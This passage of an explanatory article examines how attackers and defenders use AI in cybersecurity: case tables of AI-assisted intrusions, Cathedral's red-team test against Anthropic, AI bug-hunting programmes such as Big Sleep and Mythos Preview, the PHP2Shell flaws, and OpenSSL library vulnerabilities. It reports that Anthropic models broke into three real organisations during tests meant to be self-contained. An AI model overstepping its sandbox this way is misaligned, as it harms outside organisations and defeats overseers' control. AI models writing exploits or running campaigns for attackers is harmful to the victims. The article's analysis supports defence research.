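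Cathedral sells AI security tools to companies and the US government, so an alarming result is good advertising for it, while Anthropic would prefer a less serious one. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the draft at The Washington Post's invitation and gave the most useful outside opinion. He thought that the researchers had found a significant problem, that every company struggles with connections to outside suppliers, and that Anthropic could have managed its own better.

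Anthropic says that Cathedral first spent several days trying to get in through Anthropic's own software, and turned to the suppliers only after that failed, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of The Washington Post's reporting. If so, the 12 hours cover only the time spent on the easiest route, which the researchers took after giving up on a harder one, as real attackers do.

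### The routes side by side

| First way in | Case | What the AI did | What people did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other software | Espionage through Claude, 2025 | Found flaws, wrote exploits, collected credentials and data | Chose targets, approved key steps |
| Other software | exploit_agent, 2026 | Wrote and launched exploits | Deployed the system |
| Other software | Cathedral's test, 2026 | Found paths through suppliers' products | Ran the test, reported the results |
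| Other software plus credentials | Criminals' login exploit, 2026 | Helped to find the flaw and write the exploit | Planned a mass attack |
| Credentials, in most intrusions | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates, 2025–26 | Explored systems, copied data | Set goals, tricked staff, demanded money |
| People, in the main campaign | Russian espionage, 2025–26 | Ran the phishing, rebuilt malware | Refined the agents' instructions |
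| People | Binance theft, 2026 | Known only as a target: thieves hijacked Binance's own tools | Staged the interview, carried out the theft |

None of the recorded attacks broke a cryptographic algorithm. No published account names a cryptographic library as the weak point either, although that remains possible in Cathedral's case, where the flaws are still secret.

Several of the attackers handled cryptographic material without breaking the cryptography itself. The 2025 espionage group's tools included password crackers, which guess passwords in bulk and check each guess against a scrambled copy stolen from the victim. These programs exploit weak passwords and do not weaken the scrambling algorithm. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates searched stolen data for signing keys. A thief with a company's signing key can produce logins that pass every check, because the signatures are mathematically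 valid.

The Russian group's attack on WhatsApp is the clearest example of attackers reading encrypted messages without breaking the encryption. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the devices of the people in a conversation can read them. The group linked its own devices to victims' accounts, which let it read their messages while the encryption kept working. It exported the victims' conversations in bulk, and its targets included at least two former senior Ukrainian officials.

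According to Binance, the thieves spent months working their way towards the engineers who develop its wallets. Its account describes no flaw in the digital signature algorithms that protect cryptocurrency. Thieves who could forge signatures would have had little reason to target the engineers.

### What a case report can establish

A well-documented case shows that someone used a particular attack method, but not how often it is used. Anthropic warns that the operations it described in September 2026 "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel it has found. If such a collection had three phishing cases and one case of another method, that would not mean phishing is three times as common.

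The same selection makes the absence of codebreaking a little more informative, because Anthropic was looking for novelty and a customer who had used Claude to break a working cipher would surely have qualified. Unlike breach investigators, an AI company can also see what attackers ask its models to do, and might notice an attempt at cryptanalysis before there was any victim. But it can't see what someone does with an openly available model on private hardware, or with another company's model, and an attacker's request for help with cryptanalysis may look just like a mathematician's.

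The entry route also reveals little about how much the AI contributed. In a case that Google described in September 2026, a suspected criminal broke into an organisation's cloud systems before setting up AI agents, which compromised thousands of credentials in under six hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials*. A table of entry routes would omit the AI's part in this attack. Anthropic argues that commentators worry too much about AI producing exploits at scale, and that the greater danger is attackers working faster and more widely at every stage. Anthropic's cases fit that view, but we can't use them to measure the uplift because nobody ran the same campaigns without AI.

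Most of the companies that publish these reports also sell products for defending against such attacks. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) used the company's November findings to promote a security product on the day Google released them. Anthropic ended its 2025 report by arguing that the abilities that made Claude useful to the attackers also make it crucial for defence. This doesn't make the incidents untrue, but it is a reason to rely on specific facts, such as which credentials the attackers stole, and to be wary of the adjectives and of the word "first", which both companies used for attacks a year apart.

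Failed attacks are seldom reported. Anthropic's figures for the 2025 campaign are unusual because they include targets that the attackers failed to breach, but "a handful" is too vague to calculate a success rate. In another Anthropic case, a Russian-speaking criminal attacked about thirty AI companies in about four days and tried more than a dozen ways of reaching an unreleased Claude model, but all of them failed. The public knows about those attempts because Anthropic could watch the attacker and chose to publish what it saw. Most organisations that repel an attack have no reason to announce it.

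The record also omits attacks that nobody noticed. Anthropic found in 2026 that its models had broken into three real organisations while attempting security puzzles that should have been self-contained. Two told the company that they had not detected the activity, according to PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*, and Anthropic was still trying to contact the third. Three organisations are too few for an estimate, but Anthropic happened to know about these intrusions, and the usual record would have missed at least two of them. The noisy tools that Google described probably get caught more often than quiet ones, so clumsy attackers would be overrepresented in the record.

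The attackers' choice of models may matter most to the question of whether AI can break cryptographic algorithms. In Anthropic's 2026 cyber cases, attackers used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious cyber activity on its more capable models, Fable and Mythos. A Mythos model found the weaknesses in HAWK and in shortened AES, so these cases show what attackers did with weaker models than the one that has made progress against algorithms.

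## AI searches for bugs in software

Since 2024, software companies and AI laboratories have used AI to search widely used programs for vulnerabilities so that developers can fix them. They have used stronger models than most of those attackers had and published far more about the results. These searches are good evidence of how well AI can find ways around encryption. They also find enormous numbers of flaws, and people often quote the totals as if every flaw would lead to an attack.

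### From a suspected flaw to an attack

An attacker starts by finding something that looks wrong, by reading a program's code or feeding the program strange input. Then the attacker has to confirm that the flaw is real, usually by making the program crash on demand. Many suspected flaws fail this test because another check in the program stops the bad input. The next step, writing an exploit, is often the hardest, because making a program do what the attacker wants is much harder than crashing it. Finally, the attacker has to get the exploit to a computer that still runs the flawed version.

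Defenders try to get a fix to everyone before that happens. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026), by the Chrome browser's security team, lists their steps as sorting the incoming reports, writing a fix, releasing an update and waiting for users to restart the browser. The fix can help attackers, because Chrome's code is public and anyone can study a change to work out which flaw it repairs, typically weeks before most users receive the fix. According to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026), attackers were using a flaw in the website software WordPress about 90 minutes after its developers released an emergency patch in July 2026. Organisations often take weeks to install a fix, as Verizon's figures showed.

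For any one suspected flaw, the chance of harm is roughly a product:

P(harm) = P(real) × P(exploit, if real) × P(attacker reaches an unpatched target, if there is an exploit)

A tool that doubles the number of suspected flaws adds no harm if the extra ones are false or developers fix them in time. A tool that makes exploits easier to write makes every flaw more likely to be exploited, including old ones that many organisations never patched. The significance of a result therefore depends heavily on which of these steps it measures.

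### The AI Cyber Challenge

The cleanest measurement of AI systems finding and confirming flaws comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. Seven of the 42 teams reached the final in August 2025, where their systems worked for about 143 hours with no human help. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, analysed the final using the teams' code and the organisers' records. The systems searched versions of 24 open-source projects, including the download tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in them, mostly new ones modelled on old bugs, so that a language model could not simply reproduce a memorised answer. To get credit for finding a flaw, a system had to supply an input that triggered it, but it did not have to write a full exploit or attack a real target.

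Together, the teams found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). In the semifinal a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%. They also found 18 real flaws, a figure Zhang and colleagues later raised to 25, of which the systems had patched 12. Points depended on a submission's type, speed and accuracy, not on how dangerous the flaw was.

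Finding 86% is less impressive than it sounds, because ordinary fuzzing triggered 34 of the 63 flaws when Zhang and colleagues ran it on the same software. Fuzzing uses no language model and feeds a program automatically varied input until it crashes. The AI systems found 22 flaws that fuzzing missed, but 15 of those were in tasks where the system was told which recent code change to examine. The language models helped with input that has to follow complicated rules, which random variation rarely satisfies. Two flaws that no team found could be reached only through several cryptographic transformations of the input, in one case using AES, and the models made too many mistakes carrying out those steps. That was a failure to use a cipher correctly, and it has no bearing on whether a model could break one.

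For most teams, more than 80% of the submitted bug-triggering inputs and more than 75% of the patches were correct, but only 23% of one team's patches were. Automatic tests also miss some bad patches. When Zhang and colleagues tried two simpler AI patching tools on the same flaws, experts rejected 38% and 46% of the patches that had passed every automatic test. Some of these patches hid the crash without removing its cause, and a few introduced new bugs.

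DARPA put the cost at about $152 per task. A task could be triggering a flaw, patching it, judging someone else's bug report or linking related findings, so $152 is not the cost per flaw. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* lists total spending of $359,000, including $82,000 for language models. Dividing the total by the 54 planted and 18 real flaws gives about $5,000 per flaw. The total covers seven teams searching for the same flaws but excludes the cost of building their systems.

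### Big Sleep and Chrome

Google's Big Sleep is an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws in real software. It grew out of joint work by DeepMind and Project Zero, Google's team of bug hunters. Big Sleep found its first flaw in late 2024, and Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown flaw of that kind in widely used software. ITPro's *Google's Big Sleep AI model just found a zero-day vulnerability* advised readers in its headline not to expect game-changing tools "any time soon".

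iTnews' *Google publishes 20 new vulnerabilities found by its Big Sleep AI* reported on a later batch of flaws, with impact ratings from low to high, in software that included a multimedia framework, printer filters and the database Redis. A Google spokesperson said that the agent had found and reproduced each one without human intervention, and that an expert checked it before Google reported it, according to Ammon News' *Google says its AI-based bug hunter found 20 security vulnerabilities*. Big Sleep's results therefore measure finding and confirming, with a person filtering out false reports before anyone outside sees them.

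In 2025 Big Sleep discovered a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database engine, that Google said was known only to attackers who were preparing to use it (The Record, *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*). If Google is right, this discovery did more good than finding many bugs that no attacker had noticed, though outsiders have only the company's word for what the attackers knew.

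By 2026 Google was running Big Sleep and a companion tool every day on new changes to Chrome's code. In May the tools caught more than 20 vulnerabilities before release, including a critical one. Google publishes the security bugs that reach Chrome's main release, so these would not normally appear in public counts.

The Chrome team also built a separate search system around Gemini, which found a flaw more than 13 years old. Two consecutive Chrome releases then fixed 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 releases combined. By late July the year's total had passed 1,800, and Google confirmed that AI had driven the increase, SecurityWeek reported. Google claims that the rate of false reports has fallen, but its account of the Chrome work includes neither the rate nor the cost.

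### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic has reported the largest numbers of bugs. On 7 April 2026 it announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release generally because of the model's hacking ability. It gave access to organisations that maintain important software through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic (2026) named Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation among the launch partners, and the programme had about 50 partners by late May.

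*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's own searches for bugs. The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine and gave the model a one-paragraph request to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain one. Separate copies then read the files and ran the program to test for suspected vulnerabilities. A final copy discarded trivial findings, and human contractors checked the most serious ones before anyone reported them. Almost all the flaws came from runs in which nobody intervened after the opening request.

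About a thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings. The worst was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely. The run that found it cost under $50, but Carlini and colleagues call that figure meaningful only with hindsight, because nobody could have known which run would succeed. A fairer estimate is a few hundred dollars per finding, plus the cost of checking it. Anthropic's later attacks on HAWK and shortened AES cost roughly $100,000 each, so cryptanalysis was more expensive, but not by the enormous factor the old slogan would suggest.

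Mythos Preview also wrote exploits, and this is where it improved most over its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave both models a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, its developer, had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. However, it could not produce a working exploit for one flaw in the software that separates customers' virtual machines in the cloud.

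Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from late May, reported that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, the top two of the four usual levels. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and considered the rate of false reports lower than that of human testers. Outsiders cannot check most of the partners' findings, because the details stay secret until the fixes are widely installed.

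Anthropic's own search of open-source projects is easier to follow because the company publishes a running count. Coopersmith (2026) recorded the figures for reports and patches on 22 May in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, and Anthropic (2026) updated the count on 2 November.

| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates found by the models | 23,019 | 37,966 |
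| Candidates that people checked | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (90.6%) | 6,009 (94.2%) |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |

The columns differ slightly because the May checks cover only candidates that the model had rated high or critical, while the November figures include other Claude models. The reported findings are also not a subset of the checked ones, since 3,225 of the 5,087 went straight to the maintainers, the people who look after each project, without an independent check. Even so, a rate of more than 90% real is remarkable for machine-written reports. By November, people had checked only about a sixth of the candidates, and maintainers had patched about an eighth of the findings reported to them.

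The severity ratings have held up less well. In April the contractors agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 reports. By May, they and Anthropic had confirmed only 62.4% of 1,752 candidates rated serious as both real and serious. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, later found that among findings that maintainers had also assessed, Claude had rated 91.5% high or critical and the maintainers 51.3%. The samples differ, so these figures don't prove that the model got worse. Maintainers, who probably know best how people use their software, were the least likely to rate findings as serious. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about vulnerabilities, but anyone can compare the ratings in Anthropic's published ledger.

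### A leap in exploiting, an unclear gain in finding

The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploiting, its *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 sets of tests, most of which measure how well a model builds exploits, into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models equal, partly because some published tests had used an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview.

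Epoch AI was much less sure that AI had become better at finding vulnerabilities. Serious vulnerability disclosures by 21 large organisations were 142% above their 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. These increases don't prove a leap in capability, because Project Glasswing also came with up to $100 million in model credits. A company that suddenly spends far more on looking for bugs will find more of them even with last year's model.

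Older models were already good at finding bugs. AISLE, a security startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Mythos Preview reported five problems in curl, whose developers had already used several AI scanners, and one turned out to be a low-severity vulnerability. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, saw no evidence that the model found issues "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier tools. Curl is a hard and slightly unfair test, though, because after so many audits it may have few flaws left for even a much better model to find.

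Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview might rival an elite security researcher at finding flaws, but that earlier models were already very good at this. It thought the practical gains were fewer false reports and better judgement of severity. The improvement in judging severity looks doubtful after Garrity's comparison.

The best counter-evidence comes from a test that Anthropic ran before the review. It gave each model one run at each of roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, which removes the effect of searching more often. Mythos Preview caused 595 of the less serious crashes, and two earlier Claude models caused roughly 250 to 275 each. This suggests that the ability to find bugs really did improve, by a little over a factor of two, although the cost per run may differ between models. The same test showed a sharper change in the ability to exploit bugs, with Mythos Preview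 taking full control of ten programs and the earlier models of none.

Anthropic's researchers mostly agree with Epoch AI about the source of the danger. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks had worried them more than its ability to find complex flaws. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin responded to other critics, who thought his explainer video about the model was too alarmist. He was "50/50" on whether people had overstated its abilities, and objected that the less impressive benchmarks are not designed to measure everything that matters.

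If Epoch AI is right, counts of newly found bugs don't measure the change that Mythos Preview brought. An attacker with a similar model could do a lot of damage just by writing exploits for published flaws, as the hackers behind exploit_agent did.

### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, one discovery went through all of these steps in public. Security researchers used OpenAI and Google models to audit the code of PHP, a programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites, and found two critical flaws (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). The flaws had survived for years, and together they could let an attacker take over a server without a password. Researchers at the security company Wiz, who helped disclose the flaws, said AI had made it substantially easier to turn the old bug into a working exploit (Cross, 2026, *PHP Patches Fix Critical PHP2Shell RCE Vulnerabilities*).

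News of the flaws leaked before the fixes were ready. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, temporarily limited access to their sites, and the Dutch national cybersecurity centre took its site offline. *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) pointed out that these were precautions, and they do not show that anyone had hacked the sites.

PHP's developers released emergency patches on 21 October. By then, several security companies had seen attempts to exploit the flaws, according to *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (Arghire, 2026). *PHP2Shell explained* (Kerner, 2026) described a worldwide rush to install the patches. On 26 October, *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported a further serious flaw, for which no emergency patch was planned. By late October, nobody had reported mass exploitation.

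OpenAI said that AI had found the problem before attackers did. That seems to be true, and it probably made a large difference, but defenders lost almost all of their lead once the news leaked. It is hard to say why mass attacks did not follow in the first days. The exploit may have been harder to use than people feared, the patches and shutdowns may have worked, or intruders may have got in and not been noticed yet.

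### Why counting flaws says little about danger

A count of vulnerabilities gives the two PHP flaws the same weight as two obscure crashes in a tool that hardly anyone uses. It also doesn't record who found each flaw. If developers find a flaw first and fix it in time, attackers lose an opportunity, so a record number of fixed bugs can mean that software is getting safer.

Many findings are not new. Anthropic's totals for reported flaws fell between October and November because many turned out to be duplicates of its other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026). Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. In one of these cases, VulnCheck notes, AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the cryptographic library OpenSSL well before Anthropic's report. Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) reports that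 AISLE's AI system had found twelve flaws in that library before Mythos Preview appeared. These overlaps inflate the counts. They also suggest that if two groups of defenders can find the same flaw independently, an attacker with a similar model might find it too.

Some reported flaws are real but harmless in practice. Anthropic's 94.2% includes flaws in code that a program does not normally reach, and flaws that maintainers do not intend to fix because the software does not promise to protect against them. Anthropic considers the number of patches a more reliable measure, although a slow one. Mandiant's AI search tool produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, according to Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities*, but only 12 of the flaws it uncovered had received an entry in the public CVE register.

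The number of vulnerabilities reported also depends on how hard people search. Epoch AI found that disclosures of serious vulnerabilities in June 2026 were more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos Preview, and attributed part of the rise to greater interest in looking for them.

A count can also understate the danger. Cloudflare and Palo Alto Networks, another Glasswing partner, both saw Mythos Preview combine several low-severity bugs into one serious exploit, so a tally of "critical" flaws would have missed those bugs. A reported but unfixed flaw is dangerous if the report leaks, as happened with PHP. In November about 4,460 of Anthropic's reported findings had no known patch, though some may be false reports and maintainers may have fixed others without announcing it.

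### The people who have to fix them

Maintainers of open-source software, many of them volunteers, were receiving a flood of poor AI-written bug reports before Project Glasswing began. According to ActiveState, Stenberg has said that even accurate AI-generated reports add to the load on overstretched maintainers. For every report, somebody has to decide whether the flaw is real, whether an attacker could reach it and whether anyone has reported it before.

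The Chrome team used to spend five to 30 minutes, or more, sorting each report. At that pace, one full-time person would need roughly two to ten years just to sort Anthropic's 37,966 candidates. Google has automated much of this work and changed its rewards for outside bug hunters to favour flaws its own tools miss. Small projects rarely have the resources to do the same.

Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down its reports because they needed more time to design patches. A high- or critical-severity bug found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average, and as of May maintainers had fixed 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. Companies that used an ordinary Claude model on their own code patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes the difference largely to the fact that the companies were repairing their own software, while open-source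 fixes usually had to wait for a volunteer.

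## Flaws in the software that carries out encryption

Volunteers struggle to maintain some cryptographic libraries. A flaw in a library can let an attacker read encrypted messages or forge a signature even when the algorithm is sound. News reports often present such a flaw as one in the encryption itself. In January 2026 AISLE announced twelve vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, a library that a large share of websites use for secure connections. Tom's Hardware's *AI-assisted cybersecurity team discovers 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities* described OpenSSL as "a security standard" and the vulnerabilities as "in the standard".

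OpenSSL is a program that implements published standards. Other libraries implement the same standards with different code, so a mistake in OpenSSL's code endangers only the people who rely on that code.

### How encryption fails when the algorithm is sound

A memory error lets an attacker read or overwrite memory that the program should have protected. A faulty certificate check accepts an impostor as the real bank. Weak random numbers make keys guessable, as with the clock-derived keys that Anderson found in banking equipment. An application can also misuse a library that works correctly, for instance by reusing a value that has to be new for every message. Code can leak a secret through timing if a calculation takes slightly longer for some keys than others and an attacker can measure the difference.

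Code for the most trusted algorithms can have such flaws. In January 2025, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.4* recorded a timing leak in the library's code for ECDSA, a widely used signature algorithm based on elliptic curves. An engineer at the software company Red Hat had found it. The leak might have let an attacker recover a private key, though OpenSSL rated its severity Low. OpenSSL fixed the leak by correcting its code, without any change to ECDSA itself.

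### Heartbleed

The best-known flaw of this kind is Heartbleed, which OpenSSL's developers introduced in a version released in March 2012 and patched on 7 April 2014. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (Blessing, Specter and Weitzner, 2021) says that up to 66% of websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public.

The Heartbleed bug arose because OpenSSL did not check the length of one kind of message, so it could send an attacker whatever was stored nearby in the server's memory. A server has to keep its private key in memory to use it, so the leaked data could include the key, along with customers' passwords. An attacker with the key could impersonate the website. If the site used an older method of agreeing on keys, the attacker could also decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

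None of this required solving a hard mathematical problem. The repair also shows that the algorithms were sound. Website owners installed the patch and then replaced their keys and certificates, because a patch doesn't make a stolen key secret again. After that, the same algorithms protected their sites as well as before. If the algorithms had been broken, new keys for them would have been as weak as the old ones.

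*OpenSSL OpenSSL Popular Crypto Implementation Library*, stack.watch's page on OpenSSL's flaws, shows only one OpenSSL vulnerability, Heartbleed, in CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. CISA added it in May 2022, eight years after the patch. OpenSSL had 153 published vulnerabilities between 2010 and 2020 alone, so attackers appear to use very few of them, though the catalogue misses attacks that nobody detected.

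### Two counts with different denominators

David Lazar and colleagues (2014) collected 269 cryptographic vulnerabilities and looked at where each mistake was. According to Blessing and colleagues' summary, only 17% (about 46) were in the code of cryptographic libraries. Most of the others came from applications that misused a library.

Blessing and colleagues gathered 312 vulnerabilities published between 2010 and 2020 in eight widely used cryptographic libraries. Of the 274 labelled by type of mistake, only 27.2% were cryptographic, while 37.2% were errors in handling memory. The cryptographic share was lower among the most severe vulnerabilities, at 2 of 56 under one scoring system and 11 of 99 under its successor.

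Heartbleed shows why the two percentages can't be combined. It was a bug in a cryptographic library and it exposed keys, but it was an ordinary memory error, so Blessing and colleagues counted it as non-cryptographic and Lazar and colleagues left it out. Both studies classify bugs by the programmer's mistake, not by what an attacker gains. The 27.2% also depends on which labels count as cryptographic. The researchers' list omits the label for faulty certificate checks, which many people would expect it to include.

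All eight libraries are written mainly in C or C++, languages in which memory errors are especially easy to make. The projects also differ greatly in how they report vulnerabilities. LibreSSL and BoringSSL both began as copies of OpenSSL, yet LibreSSL had only six published vulnerabilities over the period and BoringSSL had one. Blessing and colleagues confirmed that the true numbers were substantially higher. They estimate that the median vulnerability in the three libraries with usable records remained exploitable for more than four years. This is a minimum, since it covers only flaws that somebody eventually found.

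### AI finds flaws in OpenSSL

No newer study on that scale seems to exist, but OpenSSL's maintainers publish a description, a severity rating and the finder's name for each vulnerability. Outsiders can therefore check what AI has found in OpenSSL far better than they can check most results from Project Glasswing.

AISLE (2025) announced its first three OpenSSL flaws in autumn 2025, when OpenSSL had registered only four for the year. One was a memory error in the code that decrypts certain password-protected messages. OpenSSL (2025) rated it Moderate and warned that it could crash a program or possibly let an attacker run code. Another was a timing leak in the code for SM2, a signature algorithm used in China. CIRCL's *CVE-2025-9231 (GCVE-0-2025-9231)* (2025) notes that the finder measured a signal that might reveal a private key but did not try to recover one over a network.

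OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6*, the maintainers' list for one version of the library, credits AISLE with all twelve of the vulnerabilities that followed in January 2026, one jointly with another researcher. ITOps Times quoted Tomáš Mráz, the OpenSSL Foundation's chief technology officer, confirming that AISLE had disclosed all twelve. In an announcement that Schneier on Security reproduced, AISLE claims credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerabilities with 2025 identifiers. Fort, an AISLE researcher, reports in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that three of the January bugs dated from 1998 to 2000. Fort also reports that OpenSSL accepted fixes AISLE wrote for 10 of its first 20 findings. The accepted fixes are better evidence of skill than the number of bugs, because writing an acceptable fix is hard.

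In April, Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found implementation mistakes in the world's most popular cryptographic libraries, and that some of these mistakes could let an attacker forge certificates or decrypt communications. They gave few details because most of the flaws had not yet been patched, but they published digital fingerprints of three reports so that readers can later confirm the text wasn't altered.

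By June, OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* had 17 new entries, eight of them credited at least partly to Anthropic staff or to a researcher working with Claude. The August batch, in Mraz (2026), in *OpenSSL Security Advisory [25th August 2026]*, had nine entries, including two that the security firm Trail of Bits found with OpenAI.

| OpenSSL announcement, 2026 | Flaws | Severity | Credited to AI groups, alone or jointly | Cryptographic failures |
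|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 12 | 1 High, 1 Moderate, 10 Low | 12 (AISLE) | 2 |
| March | 1 | 1 Low | 0 | 1 |
| April | 7 | 1 Moderate, 6 Low | 5 (AISLE, one shared with Anthropic) | 0 |
| June | 17 | 1 High, 5 Moderate, 11 Low | 8 (Anthropic or Claude), 2 (AISLE) | 7 |
| August | 9 | 3 Moderate, 6 Low | 2 (Trail of Bits with OpenAI) | 1 |

The last column is based on a rough sorting of the maintainers' descriptions. It covers flaws that could leave data unencrypted or unprotected against tampering, make the library accept a forgery, expose a key or its use, or select a weaker method than intended. These make up 11 of the 46 flaws, or 24%, close to the 27.2% for the previous decade, although the two sorts use different criteria. Nearly all the rest could crash a program, corrupt its memory or use up its resources. Both High-severity flaws were memory errors, which also fits the older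 pattern.

Few of the flaws were near the core mathematics. Most were in surrounding code that reads certificates, unpacks messages or manages network connections. OpenSSL has a separate module for algorithms that the US government has approved, and the flaw descriptions list it as affected in only three of the 46 cases. The module doesn't contain every algorithm in the library, so three is a low estimate of how many flaws were in code that performs encryption.

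Seven of Anthropic's eight June findings were cryptographic failures, and they were the only such failures in that batch. In AISLE's January batch, two of the twelve findings were cryptographic failures. A program that accepts a forged message usually keeps running normally, so fuzzing, which looks for crashes, tends to miss the flaw. To find it, someone must know which security properties the algorithm should provide and notice that the code doesn't provide them. This takes real cryptographic knowledge, but no new mathematics.

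It is unclear how much of that knowledge came from the model. OpenSSL names Claude in only one of the eight entries, the High-severity memory error. In the other seven it names Alex Gaynor of Anthropic, who contributed to the April report on Mythos Preview. It is reasonable to suspect that the model did much of the searching, but the credits don't prove it. Some finders with no listed AI connection may also have used AI, so the table may undercount AI-assisted findings.

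### Low severity and critical scores

OpenSSL rated five of the seven cryptographic failures Low and two Moderate. From its descriptions, none appears to affect ordinary web connections. One could let a malicious correspondent recover a victim's private key, but it mattered mainly for specialised certificate systems and custom applications. Another could make every message encrypted under a key use the same starting value, which destroys confidentiality. That flaw affected only programs that combined an uncommon mode of encryption with a function that OpenSSL's documentation recommends against.

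Outside ratings of a flaw can differ greatly from the maintainers' own. In April, AISLE and Anthropic were both credited with finding a flaw in OpenSSL's code for one way of using AES. OpenSSL rated it Low because the worst likely result was a crash, the flaw revealed no data, and it affected only certain processors under unusual conditions. According to Fort, the US National Vulnerability Database scored the same flaw 9.1 out of 10, or Critical. A reporter could truthfully write that AI had found a "critical" flaw in AES code and still mislead readers into thinking that AES itself had been broken. OpenSSL's rating seems the better guide because the maintainers explain it in detail.

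AISLE reported that flaw 63 days before Anthropic did. Fort thinks this supports his view that the system built around a model matters more than the model itself, a claim AISLE also uses to market itself. He concedes that one shared discovery can't settle the question.

The totals should also be read with caution. By 12 November stack.watch had counted 68 OpenSSL vulnerabilities in 2026, compared with 18 in all of 2025, and OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.5* lists another from 17 November. Some of the rise probably reflects heavier searching, as with other software. Publicity after Heartbleed may have similarly raised the count for the version that introduced that bug.

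The number of registered vulnerabilities also depends on how maintainers classify flaws. In May 2026, Agarwal reported a timing leak in OpenSSL's SM2 code, with measurements and demonstrations. OpenSSL treated it as an ordinary bug and did not register it as a vulnerability. It had registered a timing leak in the same file in 2025, and in September 2026 it registered one in another part of the SM2 signing process. These decisions may all have been reasonable, but a count of registered vulnerabilities includes only two of the three leaks.

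### Where to put the borderline cases

Most doubtful cases can be settled by asking whether the attack would still work if a program carried out the published procedure exactly and people used it as its designers intended. If so, the algorithm is at fault. Otherwise, the fault lies with whatever departed from the procedure, which may be the library, the application that calls it or a setting.

| Case | Why | Class |
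|---|---|---|
| Signing code leaks a key through timing | Other code could compute the same signature without the leak | Library |
| The library ignores a fresh value that the application supplied | The application did its part | Library |
| An application reuses a value that should be fresh | The library did as instructed | Other software |
| A server chooses a less preferred key agreement despite a correct setting | A library defect overrode the setting | Library |
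| An administrator leaves a long-broken algorithm switched on | Specialists had already withdrawn their trust in it | Settings |
| Every faithful version of a published protocol is open to the same attack | The design is wrong | Algorithm |

The fifth case is debatable, since an attacker who exploits an obsolete algorithm does defeat some mathematics. But a model that only applies a known break to a badly configured server has shown no new ability in cryptanalysis, so counting the attack as a broken algorithm would exaggerate what the model can do. If the model discovers the break itself, the discovery should count as breaking an algorithm.

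One flaw in OpenSSL's June list is harder to classify. Programs that encrypt with RSA first add padding, which is extra data arranged in a fixed pattern. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that a program which reveals whether the padding looked right can give away the message. The June flaw was a new instance of this problem. OpenSSL fixed it by changing how the library responds to bad padding, without changing RSA, so under the test it is a library flaw. OpenSSL knew of no application that exposed the flaw to remote attackers and thought it very unlikely that one existed.

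Some cryptographers would object that a padding scheme programmers have kept implementing incorrectly since 1998 is itself badly designed. That is a fair criticism, and it also applies to algorithms that are unusually hard to program without timing leaks. It is still sensible to record a library flaw and note that the design is fragile, because classifying it as an algorithm flaw would wrongly suggest that careful code can't prevent the attack.

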